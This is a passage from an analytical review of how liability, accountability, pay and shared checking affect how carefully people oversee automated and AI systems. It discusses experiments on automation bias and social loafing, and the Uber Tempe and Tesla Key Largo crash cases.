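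Guerra and colleagues expect makers to provide better records. A maker that can avoid paying by proving the user's negligence has good reason to install a black box in a car or a decision log in a surgical robot. But the same incentive could lead it to record every warning a surgeon dismissed while leaving out the dozens of false alarms that came before. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor and finds that the best liability rule depends on what the legally usable record can show. Chan warns that developers can design this record as well as the medical advice. If liability depends on the overseer's negligence, a regulator might therefore need to decide what the log must contain.

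## Experiments that make people accountable or pay them to check

The economic models predict that overseers who bear more of the loss will usually check more. A direct test would be to raise the stakes for a randomly chosen half of the people checking a machine's work and count the errors each half catches. Psychologists have run a few experiments like this, telling some people that they would have to explain themselves afterwards, and other researchers have offered money. A short interview or a bonus of a few pence isn't much like a lawsuit, but these experiments can still show whether higher stakes change how people check.

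### Students who expected to explain themselves

The main evidence that accountability helps comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Much as in Skitka's baseline study, students flew a simulator with an imperfect automated aid, but some had to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than students who had nothing to justify. Students accountable for other goals, such as tracking a target or responding quickly, didn't show the same benefit.

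Accountability therefore seems to direct people's effort towards whatever they expect to answer for. For example, a radiologist who has to explain every late report is accountable for speed, and might check less as a result.

It is less clear which part of being accountable made the difference. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) notes that the students had to justify both their strategies and their outcomes. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) notes that in earlier research the experimenter posed as an authority figure and stayed during the session, and people tend to comply with authority. A radiologist is more likely to face a lawyer years later than an authority figure in the room.

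Wilkins tested whether accountability still worked with no authority figure present. Forty people played a game in which they managed resources alongside an AI agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. Those who expected the interview shared more resources with the agent. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to be the published version of the study, reports that they also took more time.

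This changed the players' own scores and the agent's, but did not significantly change their combined score. Wilkins measured 11 outcomes, so one could easily have differed by chance, and the three that differed are closely related. People who expect an interview may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, such as being generous to a partner, whether or not it improves the result.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The accountable students may have made up for the worse aid by looking more carefully themselves. But each of the four groups had only about 13 students,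 too few to show that accountable students made equally many errors with either aid. Even the better aid failed one time in five, which reminded students to check far more often than the clerk whose customs tool makes one error in 1,000 declarations.

### Professional pilots

Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation, one by Skitka's group and one by Shah and Bliss. But Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had published a third in 1998, with less encouraging results. They studied 25 professional pilots of aircraft with highly automated cockpits and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

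Mosier's team also found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they had been in.

This correlation can't show that assigning blame makes pilots double-check more, because the researchers didn't choose who felt accountable. Suppose 50 of 100 pilots are conscientious and double-check 80% of the time, while the other 50 double-check 40% of the time. If 40 of the conscientious pilots and 10 of the others say they feel accountable, those who feel accountable will double-check 72% of the time and the rest 48%. The difference is 24 percentage points, even though feeling accountable has no effect on anyone's behaviour in this example.

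The cause could also run the other way, with pilots describing themselves as accountable because they remembered checking carefully. Their memories weren't very reliable either. When they explained their decisions, pilots often "remembered" warning signs they had expected but that had never appeared. This is a problem for any accountability system that relies on overseers' own accounts of what they checked.

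The lack of a significant effect is also weak evidence that accountability doesn't help. With 12 or 13 pilots in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only improvements of more than one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Two conference reports from 1996 give a more favourable impression. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) covers one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. According to its abstract, participants in both experiments who "perceived themselves as accountable" for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. The abstract of *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises its results in similar terms. Neither abstract mentions whether making people accountable had any effect.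 The comparison was between pilots who felt accountable and pilots who didn't, but someone who read only these abstracts could conclude that making pilots accountable had worked.

The experiment might have failed to change pilots' behaviour partly because pilots already carry a great deal of responsibility, and expecting to explain a simulated flight to a researcher adds little to it. US aviation rules make the *pilot in command* directly responsible for the flight and give them final authority over it. International rules do much the same, whether or not the pilot in command is at the controls.

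Even this degree of responsibility doesn't prevent lapses. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt describe the December 1972 crash of an L-1011 airliner whose crew became preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light and didn't notice that someone had accidentally switched off the autopilot. About 100 people died, including the captain. The crew of a DC-9 were later so busy correcting an unstable approach that they landed with the wheels up.

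These pilots had their own lives at stake as well as the legal responsibility, so a larger share of the liability seems unlikely to have helped them. In both cases a real problem drew the crew's attention away from something else. But we can't judge from accidents how well the rule works overall, because they leave out every flight where a captain noticed a problem in time, and there is no comparable group of airliners with nobody in charge.

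### Reminding people that they are responsible

Employers often remind people that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a reminder in personnel selection. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that assessed their suitability. One group received general information about the system, a second also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard condensed the applicants' data.

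The warning about errors led people to verify the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but the statement about responsibility did not. People who verified more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this was only a correlation.

One plausible explanation is that the warning gave people a new reason to check. In the customs clerk model, a warning raises the clerk's estimate of the error rate, while a reminder of responsibility can at most raise the share of the loss that the clerk expects to bear. People choosing between job applicants may also have assumed they were responsible before being reminded. Either way, the result is evidence against relying on a line above the "approve" button that tells overseers they are responsible.

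### Answering for the method or for the result

Researchers also distinguish between two kinds of accountability. Under *process accountability*, people expect to justify how they reached a decision. Under *outcome accountability*, they expect others to judge them only by how it turned out. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in 1996 and found that process accountability tended to improve people's judgement, while outcome accountability tended to add noise to it.

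Judging people by results can make their results worse, partly because a single result is weak evidence of how carefully someone worked, especially when errors are rare. Suppose an AI makes an average of one error per 1,000 cases, and a careful overseer catches 80% of its errors while a careless one catches 40%. After each overseer has checked 1,000 cases, an employer who looks only at missed errors would blame about 18% of careful overseers and find no fault with about 55% of careless ones.

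The overseers learn just as little from their results. Those who are careless have no reason to change while their record is clean, and missing an error may lead a careful overseer to abandon a good method. If the employer instead asks which documents the overseer compared, each case provides some evidence about the overseer's method, including the 999 in which the AI was right.

Outcome accountability can also make people defensive. Someone who can't control the result can still prepare an excuse, and "I followed the AI" may be a good one. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that greater accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse ones. In a review that Wilkins cites, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) found that accountability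 usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views.

Legal liability meets the first of these conditions, since doctors know in advance that a patient might sue. It often fails the second, because doctors may already know which decision a jury would favor. A radiologist may have read, for example, that mock jurors usually side against doctors who overrule an AI's cancer warning.

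The liability rules also create different kinds of accountability. Strict liability depends only on the outcome. Negligence is closer to process accountability, but a court examines the overseer's care only after someone has been hurt, so overseers who skip the check on 1,000 correct declarations never have to explain themselves. A deployer can come much closer to process accountability than a court can by reviewing a random sample of its overseers' decisions, including those that turned out well.

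Process accountability has its own weakness, because people can pretend to follow a process. If a hospital requires radiologists to tick a box confirming that they read the scan before opening the AI's result, some will tick it without having read the scan first.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly copied greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. (The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves to control the errors.) When people had to enter the correct value each time they rejected an answer, they rejected fewer answers, both wrong and right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer that requires a written reason for overruling the AI, but not for agreeing with it, could similarly discourage people from reporting errors.

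### Paying people to check

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

This was a weak incentive. A typical participant could expect to win about 7.5 pence for checking ten tables, which took around nine minutes, and may have thought they couldn't win even that. But effort alone could not have caught some of the errors. People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had misspelled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A larger bonus might have led them to read the rules more closely, but it couldn't have given them an accountant's training.

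An experiment with 180 people, which its authors first released in November 2025, used a more targeted payment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer if

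P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. The last term is then 1/6, so the person accepts the AI's answer unless their own would be at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right. A bonus of λ/P_H for each correct answer that people work out themselves can remove this bias. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25 pence.

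Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the US, 60 for each of three payment schemes, and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but could get a bonus of 6 pence only on images where the AI was unsure. All three schemes paid at most £1.80.

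| Payment scheme | Share of AI answers accepted without solving | Average images completed | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 25.4 | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 26.9 | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 23.6 | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The payments clearly changed how often people deferred to the AI. The bonus on every image cut this by about three quarters, but accuracy didn't improve. Many participants had found that they could choose to solve an image and then enter the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45% with the bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% without a bonus. Some of these participants had probably worked out the answer and agreed with the AI. But others admitted they did it for the money, including one who would "go ahead and take the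 additional bonus payment" when sure the AI was right.

An employer that rewards a visible sign of checking risks the same result. People clicked "solve" because it was the only evidence of independent work, much as the accountant in the tax example presses "approve" without reading the return.

The targeted bonus looks better, especially on the images where people usually beat the AI. Accuracy on those images, the experiment's closest approximation to a catch rate, rose by more than seven percentage points. But people found this scheme more mentally demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying the average number completed by the average accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. The targeted bonus is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding wrong answers matters more than completing more images.

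Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report the overall improvement of one percentage point as highly significant, but it amounts to only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test wouldn't come close to detecting a difference that small. Their method of weighting the data seems to have treated the sample as if it included thousands of people. The larger gain on the images where people beat the AI, 0.25 standard deviations, wouldn't be statistically significant in an ordinary test either. But the drop in how often people deferred was over 1.3 standard deviations, which an ordinary test would easily detect.

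The experiment also left out the part of the model that most resembles liability. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so β was zero. If each wrong answer had cost 54 pence, the model predicts that people would have used their own answer whenever it was at least about two percentage points more likely to be right than the AI's. They would have lost the money for a wrong answer whether or not they clicked "solve", so the penalty would be harder to game than the bonus. The experiment didn't test whether such a penalty would lead to more careful work or only to more anxious guessing.

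### The experiment nobody has run

As of late 2026, no experiment seems to have randomly assigned overseers different legal shares of the loss from an AI's errors and then measured how well they check. De Chiara and colleagues' case for holding experts liable depends on liability leading them to check, and no one has measured how strongly it does.

Recent experiments come close in some respects. Nguyen and colleagues varied the liability rules, but their participants were mock jurors who divided the fault after an accident. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The experiment randomly varied whether the score appeared to come from a person or an AI, but not who would be held accountable for the mistake. Angelova and colleagues' accident experiment in Jena did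 vary liability, and another student could lose money, but participants paid for safety with a single click and had no machine to watch.

A realistic version would be expensive because AI errors would be rare, so researchers would need many checks to observe enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 AI errors in each of two groups, even if every error counts as an independent observation. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, that takes 1,450 checks per group, which a laboratory can manage. At an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 290,000 per group. This may be one reason laboratory experiments use such unreliable machines, but liability could have a quite different effect when errors are rare. A customs office that handles a million declarations a year could collect enough data in about seven months if it could find the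 errors its clerks missed.

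## How sharing a check changes effort and felt responsibility

Researchers have tested whether people check less carefully when somebody else is checking the same work. People often put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly when others were doing it too. A related idea is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less responsible because others could also act. Both can happen without any change in who is liable.

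Even the purely self-interested customs clerk would check less in some of these cases. A fully liable clerk stops checking once the AI gets fewer than one declaration in 1,600 wrong. If a colleague has already removed 80% of the errors, the clerk is still fully liable but stops checking once the AI gets fewer than one in 320 wrong, because only a fifth of the errors are left to find.

In a 1993 review, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people loaf more on shared work when nobody can assess each person's contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner does it well and when the partners' work overlaps. At least the last two conditions usually apply to someone checking a reliable AI.

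### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. They analysed the work of 42 students, who each spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long.

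Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with a red square around each defect it had found. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session but missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), while students working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). The second group therefore missed more than twice as many. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and of how responsible they felt.

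Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. In an earlier study they cite, people opened the information that would have exposed an automated assistant's mistake, but missed the mistake and afterwards had no idea what the information was. A log of which invoices a customs clerk opened, and for how long, could easily fail to show a difference like the one between the two groups of students.

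But Cymek and colleagues inferred loafing from the missed defects; their direct measures of effort showed none. The missed defects also have other possible explanations. Students working alone had been finding defects all session, while those with the robot had seen no unmarked defects in the previous 240 boards. People are worse at noticing rare things, so rarity might explain the gap even if sharing the task had no effect. The students had also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed from the start. And the gap is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that working with the robot can't improve detection.

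Even with the lower catch rate, the robot and a student together found many more defects than a student alone. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects. The robot's 91 correct marks plus the 3.3 defects that students added come to 98%, assuming nobody removed a correct mark.

### Two people who check little more than one

Loafing is easier to see when each check leaves a record. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment where 36 people supervised an automated controller in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. The controller made 144 decisions, and checking each one required opening two readings. Some people worked alone, while others had a partner at the next desk checking the same decisions and knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

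People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit from the second person. If each partner had checked as many decisions as a solo worker, and they had chosen which ones to check independently, together they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the expected gain. People with a partner knew they weren't solely responsible, but they didn't report feeling significantly less liable or less motivated.

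Skitka also tested pairs in the flight simulation where students with an automated aid had missed more events. This time, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

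Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Neither number changed significantly when students had a second person with them, when each directive included the word "Verify", or when training told students they must verify the directives. Students followed fewer wrong directives if their training had described the two kinds of error people make with automated aids (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

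Loafing may not have been the cause. Skitka didn't measure how much each person checked, and co-pilots busy with arithmetic may have had little attention to spare. But a hospital would face much the same problem if it added a second reader who also had to answer the phone.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

Overseers sometimes share the work with an AI, which can also take over part of the decision. *Don't blame me* tested how this affects felt responsibility. In the experiment, 274 people each watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. At the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. One group could choose from six actions. For the other groups, the AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of them.

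On the first nine flights, the remaining options always included the right one. On the tenth, every option led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it. Those with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, but ratings did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six. The one-option group was also the only one to make significantly more accurate decisions.

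That improvement came from the AI, since a person whose only option is always right can hardly go wrong. Cutting the options from six to two didn't reliably help, which is more surprising because random guesses would then be right half the time instead of one time in six. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, offers a likely explanation. The researchers kept the wrong options that people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so the AI mostly removed actions that few people would have taken anyway.

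The experiment can't show that people who feel more responsible are better at catching an AI's errors, because the AI made no errors until the last flight. People given only one option rejected it in about 3% of decisions, and rejecting it couldn't have saved the drone.

Having no choice may also be harmful in the longer term. Faas and colleagues found that people with one option felt less autonomous and thought the work less meaningful, and that these gaps widened during the session. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. However, they learned after every flight whether they had saved the drone, so making accurate decisions may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than the other way round.

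Participants also rated how responsible the system's developer was, and these ratings didn't change significantly with the number of options. The responsibility that overseers stopped feeling therefore didn't pass to the developer. Unlike shares of a legal loss, feelings of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Taking more of the blame

In four studies with 1,801 people in total, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that participants held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human colleague (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). Diffusion of responsibility would instead predict that people who work with an AI blame themselves less. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The person in the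 story worked with either a colleague or an AI, and nothing indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

Three of the comparisons asked people to imagine that they were on the team themselves:

| The team's mistake | Responsibility people took when working with a colleague | Responsibility people took when working with an AI |
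|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (third study) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

In the remaining comparisons, people rated another person's responsibility 9 to 14 points higher when that person's teammate was an AI.

People were less inclined to shift responsibility onto an AI than onto a colleague. They took about half of it or slightly more when they imagined working with an AI, and a little less than half when they imagined working with a colleague. But the scale had no option for the bank or the company that made the AI, so anyone who thinks software can't be responsible had to blame the human. With a real loan, the same people might have blamed the company that made the AI.

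Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*. People see an AI as less free to choose than a colleague, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points. But that study asked about another employee, so it is less certain that perceived autonomy also explains why people blamed themselves.

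### Blame, control and effort

People may assign responsibility to whoever appears to have had control, which would explain the apparent conflict between the drone and loan studies. A drone overseer with one option can't change what happens, while a loan officer working with an AI seems to be the only member of the team who could have decided otherwise.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 people to judge a human reviewer after an AI-assisted legal decision had gone wrong. Participants held the reviewer less responsible when the AI had done more of the work. On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 when the AI had only organised documents, 4.44 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious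 procedural errors. But Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so we can't tell which of these affected the ratings.

People can feel in control of a check and accept blame for its failure without having put much effort into it. A radiologist might skim a hundred AI-drafted reports in an afternoon, feel in control because she could send any of them back, and sincerely accept the blame months later when one turns out to have missed a tumour. Participants in the loan studies were asked about responsibility only after they had learned of the mistake, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure behaviour. People might check more if they expected to blame themselves later, but these studies couldn't test that because participants had nothing to check.

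Some studies measured both checking and felt responsibility. People in the chemical plant checked less when they had a partner, and students found fewer defects when they inspected circuit boards after the robot, but neither group reported feeling significantly less responsible. The students had strongly agreed that they felt responsible, so there was little room for a difference to show. By contrast, Skitka's earlier study found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, but this was only a correlation.

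A hospital therefore can't infer how many errors its radiologists catch from whether they say they feel responsible. Even if a new contract moves 60% of the liability to the software's maker, radiologists might still feel entirely at fault for a missed tumour.

### When a second check adds safety

Individual feedback can reduce loafing in pairs. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used a task similar to the one in the chemical plant experiment, but with automation that sometimes failed. People who knew only the pair's result counted found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar experiment in which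 individual feedback also reduced loafing.

An employer could apply this to AI oversight by telling each overseer how many planted errors they had caught.

Hiding the first checker's results from the second, called *blinding*, may also help. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms. People searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and tried not to mistake an F for it. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the blinded experiment, the second inspectors saw no marks from their partner, while in the nonblinded one they saw marks that were accurate for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped appearing. The table shows the share of targets that people found, over the whole session in the blinded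 experiment and in the last quarter of the nonblinded one.

| Could the second inspector see the first one's marks? | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Yes | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

Pairs found far more targets than one person in both experiments, though they also raised more false alarms. Cymek found no sign of loafing when second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. The second inspectors were not significantly faster or worse at finding targets than people working alone. The first inspectors may have tried harder because they knew somebody would see their work.

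These results probably make visible marks look safer than they are. Cymek scripted the marks and combined the results of people who had worked separately, so a second inspector couldn't copy a real partner's mistake. The marks also never pointed to a harmless area. The imaginary partner failed by marking nothing for 80 images, which is easier to notice than an occasional miss.

Other experiments did find loafing when people could see a reliable partner's results. Cymek describes a 2022 study with Dietrich Manzey in which second checkers who saw such results checked much less, but those who didn't see them showed no loafing. Participants in that study had two other tasks to do at the same time, unlike the people searching for letters. Cymek also describes Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, in which people looking for errors in a document spent less time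 and missed more errors if they followed a highly reliable checker, but not if they followed a less reliable one.

Much AI oversight resembles the cases in which a second check added least. The overseer sees the AI's answer first, knows it is usually right and has other work waiting. A hospital could instead have radiologists record their findings before the software shows its marks. In a Dutch breast-screening programme that Cymek cites, blinded double reading found marginally more cancers than unblinded reading, with slightly more false alarms. But even blinded readers can miss the same things, and a second reading doesn't help if neither the software nor the radiologist can recognise a tumour.

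Blinding also loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. The hospital could instead hide the marks on a random sample of scans. This would save more time and show how much its radiologists find unaided, but it wouldn't protect patients whose radiologist saw the marks from the start.

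## How courts and jurors divide fault after an accident

An overseer deciding how carefully to check has to guess who would bear the loss if an error got through. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because a customs clerk with an even chance of bearing the whole loss or none of it has the same average incentive as one who is certain to bear half. But the clerk needs some basis for the guess, and past cases are the obvious source. Some of the best-documented involve people who were supposed to watch the road while a car's software did some or all of the driving.

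### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, so the response was left to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

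Video shows that Vasquez looked down from the road about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Streaming records show that a television program was playing on her account throughout the trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging app on another phone.

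The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber's cars switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

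Uber already had a rule against using a phone at the wheel and treated breaking it as one of the most serious offences. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving and had never received a reprimand. A few months earlier, she had won a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

If a company reviewed one shift in 20 at random, a driver who watched television on every shift would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 shifts unnoticed. A reprimand this likely might deter drivers more than a homicide charge that very few of them will ever face, although nobody tested this at Uber. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

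Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment instead of the original charge, negligent homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

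Other safety drivers could reasonably infer that a criminal court may punish them and not their employer. Fear of prosecution could affect drivers' choices before or early in a trip, such as whether to start a television show, though this is only an inference. In this case, the show began streaming 42 minutes before the crash, when the driver had plenty of time to think about the consequences. That fear could have had much less effect on the driver's actions in the last six seconds.

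### A third of the fault in Florida

A Miami jury put far more of the cost on the maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

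Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Share of fault | Share of compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
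|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | about $86 million | none | about $86 million |
| Tesla | 33% | about $43 million | $200 million | about $243 million |

Tesla therefore had a third of the fault but about three quarters of the total damages. McGee never faced a bill for $86 million because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Insurance Journal, 2026). His 67% share of the fault mattered mainly because it reduced what Tesla owed.

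The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, software to block Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these safety features were not customary in 2019 and that more automatic braking could cause crashes when a car brakes for something that isn't there. It adds that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator.

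Tesla's argument that it followed industry custom is weaker for the camera than for the braking. General Motors had been selling a car with a driver-facing camera since 2017, and its hands-free system worked only on mapped highways. McGee's use of the accelerator is a better argument for Tesla, because it suggests that McGee had more control over the car than someone only supervising it.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That limit would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

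The verdict probably gives other drivers little financial reason to pay more or less attention. Hardly any driver could pay even a third of $129 million. A driver with $500,000 in insurance and savings can lose at most $500,000, whether the jury assigns them 33% of the fault or 67%. Drivers also have a reason to pay attention because they could die in a crash, and the verdict doesn't change that risk.

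How courts divide fault seems more likely to affect drivers' attention through the makers of driver-assistance systems than directly. A maker that expects to pay for crashes that happen when drivers stop watching the road has a reason to install cameras that detect inattention and to prevent the system from running where it isn't safe. But this is inference, and a maker could also respond by adding warnings that help it in court and do little to keep drivers alert.

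According to Electrek, the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. If a maker can keep such data to itself, a court may blame the driver too much or too little, and careful drivers can't count on it to protect them.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The legal counterpart is a *liability sink*, a person held liable for a system's mistakes although others had more power to prevent them, which is much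 the same as the "liability sponge" that Htin describes.

Tesla staged the footage in a 2016 video with the claim that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", a line quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Testing Elish's claim requires comparing a person's blame with their control, which could mean control over the car alone or also over the conditions they work in. Vasquez could have steered or braked at any moment, so she had a great deal of control over whether the car hit Herzberg. But she couldn't restore the second safety driver or turn on Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The criminal case fits the moral crumple zone if control includes these conditions, because the court punished only Vasquez. It fits less well if control means only the ability to stop the car.

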